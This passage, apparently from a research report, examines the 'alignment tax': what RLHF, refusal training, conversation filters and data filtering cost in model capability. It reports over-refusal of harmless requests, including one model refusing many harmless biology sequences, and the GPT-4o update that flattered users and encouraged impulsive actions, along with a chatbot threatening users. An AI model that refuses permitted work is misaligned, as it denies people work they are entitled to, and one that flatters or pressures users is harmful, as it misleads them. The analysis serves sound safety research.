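Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment at the time than training larger ones. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default in its paid service in January 2022.

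### Large and small models at Anthropic

OpenAI had to repair the damage that preference training did to its models' test scores, but Anthropic's researchers found that large models might not suffer any. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) reported that modest alignment measures didn't hurt large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) then tested full preference training on models of various sizes, up to 52 billion parameters.

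Bai and colleagues tested the models on general knowledge, common sense, trivia and story completion. After preference training, the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better when the prompt contained no examples, and about as well as before when it did. The smaller models did much worse than before. Bai and colleagues put the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters. They answered the question of whether alignment training harms a large model's abilities with "an almost-categorical no".

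The result on programming was similar. They took models already trained on Python code and gave them preference training based on ordinary conversations, with hardly any code. The large models then solved more programming problems, presumably because they had become better at following instructions in general, while the small models solved fewer.

These gains were modest, as Bai and colleagues emphasise. A short prompt with a couple of examples improved the untrained code model's programming slightly more than preference training did. The threshold of 10 billion parameters may partly reflect how Anthropic ran the experiment, because the people giving feedback had been talking to the 52-billion-parameter models, so smaller models had to learn from judgments of answers unlike their own. Bai and colleagues think the main reason for the threshold is that larger models learn new tasks more efficiently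 and forget less of what they knew.

Because the alignment tax changes with model size, a researcher who had only small models in 2022 would have measured a large tax and concluded that the tradeoff premise was right. Results on today's models may be just as poor a guide to much more capable ones, and could overstate or understate the tax.

### What later work adds

The 2022 experiments are old for this field, and nobody outside the leading companies can repeat them on the strongest current models, because the companies don't release the versions that come straight out of pretraining. OpenAI did publish one comparison for a later model, in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It gave the model the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after preference training, and the average scores were 73.7% and 74.0%, so the training left GPT-4's knowledge of the material about the same. The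 report also found that the trained model was worse at judging how likely its answers were to be right, which is a loss for both safety and usefulness.

Researchers working on open models have kept finding problems to fix in preference training. In a 2023 paper, Lin and colleagues tested ways to keep RLHF from erasing a model's earlier abilities, and found that averaging the model's parameters from before and after the training worked better than more complicated methods. The 2026 dissertation argues that the usual way of training on pairs of answers treats each pair as a simple right-or-wrong question and ignores what developers already know about how good the answers are, which can lead to badly calibrated changes in the model. It reports that its remedy, MaPPO, which adds that knowledge, improves alignment across several families of models.

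This later work doesn't overturn the 2022 finding that preference training makes a model much more useful for little money. But it suggests that developers have to work to avoid damaging the model, and that the benefit barely shows up in scores on knowledge benchmarks.

### Following instructions, telling the truth and avoiding harm

"Alignment" in these experiments covers doing what the user asked, saying things that are true, and not causing harm. Preference training improved these by very different amounts.

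InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 mostly by following instructions better. It was more likely to attempt the right task and to respect users' limits, such as writing two paragraphs or fewer. OpenAI had told the contractors who produced the training data to put helpfulness to the user first when the user's wishes conflicted with avoiding harm, and it left the harder decisions about refusing requests to future work.

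Truthfulness improved too. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The gains on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, were small but statistically significant when people judged the answers. Two researchers pointed out to OpenAI that an automatic scoring method had made these gains look larger. The smallest InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

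InstructGPT's results on harm were much weaker. When researchers told InstructGPT and GPT-3 to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When they told the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. InstructGPT also showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they usually followed instructions even when the result could harm people.

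Customers therefore paid mainly for a model that did what they asked. Some presumably also wanted truthfulness, since a company can't rely on a tool that invents facts, and most companies don't want their chatbot to insult people. But hardly any of the gain involved reducing harm to people outside the conversation, which is the kind of harm that the car and aviation industries were slowest to prevent.

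Unlike OpenAI, Bai and colleagues trained for harmlessness directly, and found that it conflicted with helpfulness. They collected two sets of judgments. In the first, people asked the model for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the second, people tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, so that the model could learn what to avoid. A reward model trained only on the first set did much worse than chance on the second, usually preferring the more harmful answer. One trained only on the second set did just as badly at recognising helpful answers.

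An early version of the combined training produced a model that recommended therapy or professional help whenever someone expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues think it had learned too much harmlessness and too little helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn because a model only has to recognise a dangerous request, and their data contained no examples of a very good reply to one. Including more requests for help in the training partly solved the problem.

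The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was weaker in larger models. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training the reward model, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for the largest. By this measure, a developer of large models would give up little helpfulness by putting much more weight on harmlessness, though the measure applies to the reward model and not the finished assistant.

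Preference training can also make a model less trustworthy. For *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju trained open models on general-purpose preference data and tested them on toxicity, stereotypes, ethical judgment, truthfulness and privacy. On average, ethical judgment improved by 31%, but truthfulness fell by 25%, stereotypical bias rose by 150% and leaks of private information rose by 12%, according to *AI Alignment*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study. Toxicity didn't improve.

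The fall in truthfulness conflicts with OpenAI's results for its larger models. Model size may explain the difference, since the largest model that Li and colleagues tested had 7 billion parameters, below Anthropic's dividing line. But Li and colleagues expect larger models to show similar problems, because other research had found that larger models aren't inherently more trustworthy in these respects. The data may also explain the difference. OpenAI chose a small team of labellers using a screening test, told them to value truthfulness and let them ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. General-purpose preference data reflects what people like in an answer, and people may like a confident falsehood.

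### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update gave more weight to what users like, and as a result the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also reinforced people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

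OpenAI said it had made several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company thought that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, the update did well in automatic evaluations, and the small number of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, and it released the update based on the other results.

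A few people objected, but their impressions were hard to quantify, and the measures closest to commercial success favoured the less safe model. If competition pushes companies to rely on those measures, preference training can make models worse in ways that users enjoy.

Still, market pressure led OpenAI to correct this mistake in three days. Users posted absurd examples of flattery online, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The flattery was easy to see and embarrassing for the company. If the model had instead given slightly worse medical advice in a pleasanter tone, users might have kept giving it a thumbs-up.

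### The case for a negative alignment tax

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, made the most explicit argument against the premise in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). It proposed that the properties that make a system aligned could also make it more capable, which would be better than the "no tax" outcome usually treated as the best case. Its main evidence was RLHF. The company pointed out that GPT-4 was both more useful and better aligned than the version that came straight out of pretraining, and that all the leading developers, including some that seemed to care little about catastrophic risk, had adopted RLHF because they couldn't compete without it.

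On this view, the ideal technique would remove the risk of catastrophe and improve AI so much that every developer had to use it. Competition would then spread safety instead of eroding it. AE Studio stressed that nobody had yet found such a technique, and that RLHF was a weak example that probably wouldn't work for much more advanced systems.

It also cited a survey in which about 65% of more than 100 alignment researchers disagreed that advancing AI's capabilities and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive. But someone could disagree with that and still think that most safety work slows a developer down.

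AE Studio's second example was process supervision, in which a developer rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. AE Studio said this method was why OpenAI's o1 did four times as well as earlier models on a test of resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. A commenter replied that OpenAI hadn't said whether it had trained o1 this way.

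In early 2025, AE Studio repeated the argument for policymakers in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, which compares alignment with the design of the F-16 fighter jet. Critics considered the jet's light weight a handicap until it won in combat. The essay lists ten recent papers in which alignment techniques improved performance. The company has a stake in the argument, since it also uses the essay to ask the government to fund the kind of neglected alignment research AE Studio does.

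The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the papers are about getting models to reason more accurately in mathematics or planning, for example by training them to criticise wrong solutions. More accurate models are better products, but calling these methods "alignment" assumes the connection that the list is meant to support. The paper by Lin and colleagues on averaging parameters shows how to reduce an alignment tax, not how to make it negative. The most relevant item is Aligner, a small model that made a larger model's answers more helpful, more honest and less harmful by correcting them. But a developer that cared only about usefulness could train the small model to correct only for helpfulness.

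### Objections from readers

That last point was the main objection in the comments on AE Studio's original post. One commenter argued that a technique invented for safety can also improve capability even if safety itself still requires extra resources. The commenter's example was a program that reviews an AI agent's planned actions before it takes them. The review could check whether a plan will work, whether it is ethical, or both. Checking both takes slightly longer than checking only whether the plan will work, even if the review as a whole makes the agent better.

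The commenter thought the same was true of RLHF. If developers told the judges to reward only helpful answers and ignore harm, the model would probably be no less capable, and some users would like it more because it refused less. AE Studio replied that RLHF is different because improving capability is integral to how it works, whereas the review program can serve either purpose. But this doesn't answer the objection, since training for helpfulness alone is also RLHF.

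In an invented example, customers rate a model straight out of pretraining 3 out of 10, a model trained only to be helpful 8, and a model trained to be both helpful and harmless 7.8. Preference training as a whole raises the rating by 4.8 points, but the harmlessness training lowers it by 0.2. A careless competitor would sell the model rated 8, not the one rated 3, so the relevant comparison for the race argument is 8 against 7.8.

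Bai and colleagues trained one model to be helpful and harmless and another only to be helpful. The purely helpful model was far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour, but it is less clear whether it was also more useful. In one test, people preferred the helpful and harmless model's answers to those of professional writers 56% of the time, and the purely helpful model's answers only 51% of the time, which would favour the careful developer. But this result was inconsistent with Anthropic's other rankings of the two models. Bai and colleagues attributed the inconsistency to the writers' unusual choice of prompts, many of which they also thought were too easy. So the test can't settle whether harmlessness training made the model less useful.

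Several other objections were about what "tax" should mean. One commenter would count only the methods that don't pay for themselves, so if 90% of alignment methods did and 10% didn't, the 10% would still be a tax. The commenter added that a method that improves a model can also be a tax if spending the same money elsewhere would have improved it more. AE Studio answered that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to gain certain capabilities. For RLHF in 2022, the comparison with a model over 100 times larger supports that answer. But this is evidence about one technique at one time, and each further round of preference training will probably add less than the last.

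Another commenter argued that alignment work might make today's products better on average while a dangerous transformative AI, meaning one that would change society profoundly, remained easier to build than a safe one. AE Studio accepted this distinction between current products and transformative AI. Someone who worries mainly about transformative AI could therefore accept all the results of the InstructGPT experiment without changing their mind about the race.

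The most hostile commenter argued that RLHF makes alignment worse because it teaches models to avoid behaviour that people recognise as bad, which hides the failures researchers need to see. The commenter also argued that it is easier to use RLHF to train a spambot that sounds human and persuades people to buy things than to train a program that removes spambots. AE Studio replied that without such techniques, popular models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax. Both could be right, since a technique can prevent some harm now and also make a different danger harder to notice.

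### How much RLHF research sped up AI

If preference training made AI more useful, it may also have made AI more profitable and attracted more money to the race. Some people concerned about catastrophic risk therefore think safety researchers shouldn't have developed it. Christiano responded in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

Paul Christiano argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder methods could fix many obvious problems. RLHF would matter more as models improved, but by then companies would have invented it anyway. He made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, from 2017 to 2020, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

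Christiano also thought that holding back RLHF would have had drawbacks. People would have underestimated what language models could do, and progress would have been slower for a while and then more abrupt when they found out. Researchers also couldn't have studied how the method fails without building it.

Christiano's critics pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. It reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. One commenter thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had caused the equivalent of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano and others thought the free, convenient chat window and improvements to the underlying model unrelated to RLHF were more important.

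OpenAI had released two similar models, text-davinci-002, which it had trained on demonstrations and highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which it had trained with reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them, though the models may also have differed in ways other than training method. The critic answered by citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted some users in early 2023 and which the critic didn't consider a viable product. This example depends on an outside researcher's guess that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF.

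The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would have been an increase of 2–5%. Christiano found that plausible, and guessed that such an increase could bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks. Overall, he estimated that AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic thought the effect was larger, because much of the new money went to companies aiming directly at general intelligence, and there was some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race.

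Neither side drew out what its position implies about the assumed tradeoff between safety and speed. If RLHF made ChatGPT succeed, it is a strong example of safety research speeding up a developer, and the people who most regret it have the best evidence for a negative alignment tax. If Christiano is right that cruder methods would have done nearly as well, RLHF did less harm by speeding up the race, but it was also a smaller commercial success for safety research. It is hard to maintain both that RLHF proves safety research is commercially valuable and that RLHF research hardly accelerated AI.

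### What follows for the tradeoff premise

A developer that refused to do any preference training in 2022 would have had a worse product than its rivals, even if it had built a much larger model. So for this one technique, the claim that safety work slows a developer overall is false. The experiments don't show that the claim is false for safety work as a whole, because a developer's other safety measures could slow it down more than preference training helps. Preference training was also only partly safety work, since InstructGPT improved most at following instructions and least at avoiding harm.

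It remains unclear whether doing slightly more safety work would slow a developer down. AE Studio accepted that a developer using a technique with a negative alignment tax may still have to choose between a little more performance and a little more alignment. Preference training would belong to the rising part of the invented example in which speed first rises and then falls as a developer puts more effort into safety. Anthropic's experiments with the weight on harmlessness suggest a small tradeoff at the margin, which shrinks as models grow. But they measured how well a reward model could rank answers, and a developer deciding whether to do more safety work would want to know the effect on sales and release dates.

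The spread of RLHF among competing developers is also weaker evidence against the race argument than AE Studio suggests. Under the race argument, developers can still keep safety measures that help them compete, so both sides would expect every company to use RLHF. Evidence against the race argument would have to come from safety measures that companies keep even though customers don't want them.

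Preference training started as a project of OpenAI's safety researchers, and companies now treat it as an ordinary part of building a chatbot. Under Dafoe's definition of residual safety, it no longer counts as safety, so it can't be evidence against the assumed tradeoff. Calling every improvement in a model's behaviour "alignment", on the other hand, makes the tradeoff seem false. Training on helpfulness and harmlessness separately, as Anthropic did, avoids both problems because the researchers fix the categories in advance.

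Preference training also depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Bai and colleagues warned that once a model's mistakes become too subtle for the judges to notice, training no longer penalises them. Customers can see when a model fails to write a story about a frog, and will pay for a model that writes it, but neither they nor the contractors can easily see a flaw in a long computer program. If the most serious dangers are of that kind, developers would have to pay for better ways of checking answers, and customers wouldn't notice the difference.

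## Experiments that measure what safety measures cost

Companies also take safety measures that few customers ask for, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, checking conversations with filters, and removing dangerous material from training data. Researchers usually test a model before and after adding a measure to see how much performance it loses, which Leike calls the performance tax. Outside researchers can retrain only models that developers publish, so most of the results come from open models much weaker than the leading companies' current ones.

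### Abilities lost during preference training

InstructGPT's scores on reading and translation tests fell during RLHF. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin and colleagues also found a pronounced loss on standard language tasks in OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. With many of the remedies they tried, the better a method protected old abilities, the less the model learned from people's preferences.

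Averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise. For example, a parameter that was 0.2 before RLHF and 0.6 after it becomes 0.4 in an equal mix. Some layers responded to averaging very differently from others, so Lin and colleagues proposed mixing each layer in its own proportion.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such remedies reduce the loss, but a slight one remains. OpenLLaMA-3B also has far fewer than the 10 billion parameters at which Bai and colleagues saw the loss disappear, so a larger model might have lost less.

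### Refusal training in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers train such a model to refuse harmful requests. Their main example was s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,000 harmful requests with suitable replies, using two datasets. In DirectRefusal, each reply has a short, fixed chain of thought and then a refusal. In SafeChain, long chains of thought come before the replies.

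Huang and colleagues measured safety by asking the model 1,000 harmful questions and having another model judge how many answers were harmful. They measured reasoning by averaging the model's accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH500) and on GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
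| Before it learned to reason | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| With DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe by this measure but lowered its accuracy by 31 percentage points, leaving it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the questions harmfully. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the drawback was almost entirely lost quality.

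Reasoning training more than tripled the share of harmful answers. A developer that skipped safety training would therefore sell a model that reasons better but gives harmful answers more often, which is the choice the race argument assumes.

The results for two other models of the same size were similar. On GPQA alone, DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered one model's score by 8 points and that of the other, a DeepSeek model, by only 1. Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little because the SafeChain replies, written by another DeepSeek model, were in a familiar style. But SafeChain made that model only slightly safer, reducing its harmful answers from 51% to 42%.

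Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea about familiar style by having the model rewrite the safety training replies in its own words before it was trained on them. If a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, they used the original reply.

Their model was s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main example. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8% accuracy on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal reduced this to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten replies reduced it to 48.7%. For R1-ACT, another safety dataset, the figures were 21.1% and 42.3%. Rewriting helped much less with a third dataset, STAR-1, where accuracy was 40.7% after ordinary training and 44.1% after training on the rewritten replies.

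Much of the loss therefore came from how the researchers had taught the model to refuse. But some of the improvement on DirectRefusal came from weaker safety. When the model trained on the rewritten replies, its share of unsafe answers, averaged over three safety tests, rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. Safety didn't change on R1-ACT, so the 21-point gain there is better evidence that technique matters.

### Training that protects other abilities

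In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) changed the training method instead of the data. Their method lets safety training change a model only in ways that hardly affect its performance on ordinary tasks.

Suppose part of a model multiplies two inputs by 2 and 5 and adds the results. On mathematics, coding and general questions, the second input is always 0, so changing the 5 to a 9 doesn't affect those tasks. It does change the model's response to harmful requests, for which the second input isn't 0. Niu and colleagues look for changes like this in each layer by running 1,000 ordinary questions through the model. In practice, few inputs are exactly 0, so they also allow changes that affect ordinary answers very slightly.

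Niu and colleagues tested the method on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two open models that already refused most harmful requests. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 7.5% to 0.2% and Qwen's from 13.8% to 0.5%. On seven tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, most scores changed by less than a point. They reported a maximum loss of 2.67%, but their results show a slightly larger drop in Llama's score for following instructions, from 96.2 to 93.2.

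Older methods often did far worse. One also reduced Qwen's harmful answers on HarmBench to 0.5%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 74.8 to 37.2, while Niu and colleagues' method left it at 75.1. Another made Qwen worse at mathematics and less safe. Niu and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, and researchers usually know best how to get good results from their own method, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 38 points.

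The method doesn't remove the tradeoff entirely. When Niu and colleagues used a larger number of ordinary questions to decide which changes to allow, the model kept more of its abilities but became less safe, because fewer changes were available for safety training.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a related method for reasoning models. They train a model on safety and reasoning together and remove any part of a safety change that would work against a reasoning change. For example, if safety training would raise one parameter by 3 and lower another by 1, but reasoning needs the second to rise, the method keeps the first change and drops the second. Sun and colleagues prove that this prevents losses in reasoning to a first approximation, which is accurate when each training step is small.

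They tested DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 671 billion parameters. For the three smaller models, they averaged eight safety scores and, separately, five scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge:

| Parameters | Safety before | Safety after | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
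| 14 billion | 65.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

Sun and colleagues describe this as effectively eliminating the safety tax. That is roughly true of the averages, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one of the two coding tests fell from 39.8 to 33.7. For the 671-billion-parameter model, they give only one general score, on a test of knowledge called MMLU, which fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Their results don't show whether the largest model got worse at coding, or at mathematics, where DirectRefusal reduced scores the most in Huang and colleagues' main example.

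### Harmless requests that models refuse

A model that scores as well as before on mathematics tests can still have become less useful if it now refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds.

Sun and colleagues measured such refusals with three sets of harmless requests, many of which resemble harmful ones. They compared several ways of training the 7-billion-parameter model. In this table, the safety score is the average share of safe responses on two sets of harmful requests.

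| Safety training | Harmless requests refused (%) | Safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 52 |
| SafeChain | 2 | 59 |
| R1-ACT | 49 | 79 |
| STAR-1 | 35 | 94 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65 | 97 |
| Sun and colleagues' method, without harmless examples | 48 | 99 |
| Sun and colleagues' method, with harmless examples | 22 | 96 |

Every method that raised the safety score above 60% made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Adding harmless examples to the training more than halved these wrongful refusals and lowered the safety score by 3 points, but the model still refused more than four times as many harmless requests as it had before the training. If wrongful refusals count as part of the tax, as they should for anyone selling the model, Sun and colleagues haven't eliminated it.

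These rates are much higher than an ordinary customer would see, because researchers choose requests that are meant to be confusing. They are more relevant to customers who work on sensitive subjects. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening the genetic designs that AI agents produce, tests three of Anthropic's recent models on biological sequences, some harmless and some coding for toxins.

Claude Sonnet 5 refused to deal with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The difference between Sonnet and Opus on toxins could be due to chance, but the difference on harmless sequences is too large for that. So two models from the same company were about equally cautious with real hazards, but Sonnet obstructed biologists' harmless work much more often. It did so because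 it failed to tell harmless sequences from toxins, and a better model or filter could reduce these refusals without relaxing the safety standard.

### Filters that check conversations

Companies can also use smaller models to check a model's conversations without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one filter that checks what the user writes and another that checks the answer as the model produces it.

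Anthropic estimated the extra computing by sampling 1,000 random exchanges from Claude.ai and calculating how much text the filters would have to process on average. It estimated that the filters would add 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users and raise the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic considered this practical, but a company that spent $1 billion a year on answering users would pay $237 million more and would refuse, rightly or wrongly, an extra 3,800 of every million conversations.

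*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system that uses less computing. A lightweight check screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that needs more computing. By Anthropic's own figures, the system refuses 0.05% of ordinary conversations and adds about 1% to computing. It still had to withstand long attempts by testers to defeat it, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have reduced the computing by accepting much weaker protection.

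A filter's relative overhead also depends on the model it protects. If answering a question takes 10 units of computing and the filter uses 1, the overhead is 10%. If a more capable model needs 50 units and the same filter still works, the overhead is 2%. More capable models may need better filters, in which case the overhead would fall less.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

A model can't easily help with a weapon if it never learned the relevant science, so developers can remove some subjects from its pretraining text. This could take extra computing to search the text, and could leave the model with less general knowledge and weaker abilities in neighbouring subjects.

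In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured this tradeoff in models with 6.9 billion parameters. They searched every document for a list of suspicious terms, which flagged about 8% of them. The stricter version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, while the less strict version used a small language model to check some of them.

Filtering the training data took O'Brien and colleagues less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The stricter filter removed 8–9% of the documents, so they repeated some of the remaining text to keep the total amount of training the same. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons, and no better than chance in one format. The researchers saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology, but they stopped training while the models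 were still well below the best of that size. Losing 8% of the documents might matter more to a developer that is running out of good text.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small can't do anything dangerous enough to measure.

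The largest model trained on text with medical words and phrases removed was about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was far less effective, equivalent to using about 1/30 of the computing. On multiple-choice medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as someone guessing. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other sciences and the humanities didn't fall noticeably. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing words and phrases did less damage to biology than removing documents.

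Filtering by word also made wrongful refusals less of a problem than filtering by document did. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen medical words refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

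The effect on medicine grew with model size, as did the effect of document filtering. A developer that wants a model to be ignorant of something would welcome this, but a doctor who wanted to use the model would lose more as models got larger. Filtering has also removed an ability that vaccine researchers need from ESM3-open, a model of protein structure and function whose developers left viral data out of its training. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the model became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and hardly any worse for other proteins.

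### A theory of what scaling can remove

Any part of the tax that comes from a model's limited size should shrink as models grow. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments of its own, divides the tax into this part and a part that doesn't shrink.

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers. Young assumes that concepts correspond to directions in which these numbers can move, so that moving them one way makes the model safer and moving them another way makes it better at chemistry. Safety training moves the numbers only a limited amount, because developers penalise large departures from the original model.

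Let α be the angle between the safety and chemistry directions, and suppose training moves the numbers by one unit. If it moves them straight in the safety direction, safety rises by 1 and chemistry changes by cos α. At 90° chemistry doesn't change, and at 120° it falls by 0.5. If the developer keeps chemistry constant instead, safety can rise by at most sin α, which is about 0.87 at 120°.

Young defines the tax rate for chemistry as cos² α, which is 0.25 at 120°. But it is also 0.25 at 60°, where moving towards safety raises chemistry by 0.5. The rate therefore measures how strongly safety and an ability are connected, but not whether they conflict. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. That is true if the two directions are opposite, but if they are the same, safety and capability rise together. Young does discuss a "negative tax",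 in which improving a capability also improves safety, but the tax rate alone doesn't show when this applies.

With many abilities, one of the two parts of the overall tax rate comes from abilities that are inherently connected to safety. Young calls this part irreducible because it depends on the data and not on the model. For instance, persuasive and manipulative writing may both depend on understanding what readers believe and feel, and knowledge of chemistry may be inseparable from some knowledge of dangerous compounds.

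The other part comes from crowding. A model represents more concepts than it has numbers in each list, so unrelated concepts overlap slightly. If their directions are random, each unrelated ability adds 1/d to the tax rate on average, where d is the length of the list. Suppose the irreducible part is 0.05 and there are 400 unrelated abilities. With 4,000 numbers, crowding adds 400/4,000 = 0.1, for a total of 0.15. With 8,000 numbers, it adds 0.05, for a total of 0.1. As d grows further, the total approaches 0.05. But if the number of abilities doubles whenever d does, the crowding stays the same.

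This holds only if concepts correspond to directions and the directions of unrelated concepts are close to random, although real models learn more organised ones. Safety must also be a single direction or a few, developers must have chosen the right ones, and the training must make only small changes. Young's results are about average behaviour, and Young expects the tax to be higher for a model that must stay safe when people try to make it misbehave.

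The theory fits the experiments by Lin, Huang and Niu and their colleagues, but Young doesn't count them as evidence for it, because many other theories would fit them too. Young proposes measuring the tax on each task across models of different sizes. If the tax falls steadily as models grow, larger models will solve the problem. If it levels off, the developer has to accept a loss or change its goal.

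### Whether the cost is falling

Existing results conflict on whether safety training hurts large models, though they suggest it hurts small ones more. Bai and colleagues found that preference training hurt only small models. In the two studies that used DirectRefusal, scores on the same 500 mathematics problems fell from 91.6% to 48.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 81.4% to 10.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model, although both models became about equally safe.

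In Sun and colleagues' experiments, however, STAR-1 reduced ability by an average of 2.5 points in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 4.0 points in the 7-billion model and 4.7 points in the 14-billion model. Larger models have more ability to lose, which explains part of the increase, but there is no sign that the loss falls as models grow. None of these studies varied size across many models while holding everything else fixed, as Young's test would require.

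The evidence that better techniques reduce the drawbacks of safety measures is much stronger. Niu and colleagues matched an older method's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench without its enormous loss of performance in mathematics. Xie and colleagues halved the performance loss from R1-ACT without making the model less safe, and Anthropic cut the computing its filters needed to a small fraction of the earlier amount. Developers have to pay for the research behind these improvements only once, and competitors can copy published methods.

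Weaker safety targets also account for some of the low figures. SafeChain had a small tax in both studies that used it because it left models answering a large share of harmful requests. A developer could therefore report a small tax by choosing an easy safety test, so any figure for the tax means little without the level of safety achieved.

The premise that safety trades off against speed depends more on the losses that remain with the best safety methods than on the largest losses measured. With the best methods, refusal training lowers open models' scores on general tests by a few points at most, and filters add about 1% to Anthropic's computing. Leike thought that a 10% performance penalty might be prohibitive in a competitive market, and these figures are well below that. But safety measures still affect customers in sensitive fields such as biology much more than the average customer,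 and a company could win them over by being less careful.

These studies also set modest goals for safety, testing whether a model refuses harmful requests or lacks dangerous knowledge. None of them measured the tradeoff involved in making sure that a very capable system isn't deceiving its developers, for which there is no agreed test. That tradeoff could be much larger, and the small tradeoff for refusals isn't evidence either way.

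### Safety tests that measure capability

The apparent tradeoff between safety and speed also depends on which tests count as safety tests. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared results on many safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore make its models larger and present the resulting rise in safety scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

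A test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions is partly a test of knowledge, so a model's score may rise without any safety work. If a company counts the higher score as a safety improvement, safety and capability will seem to go together, and the tradeoff premise will look false.

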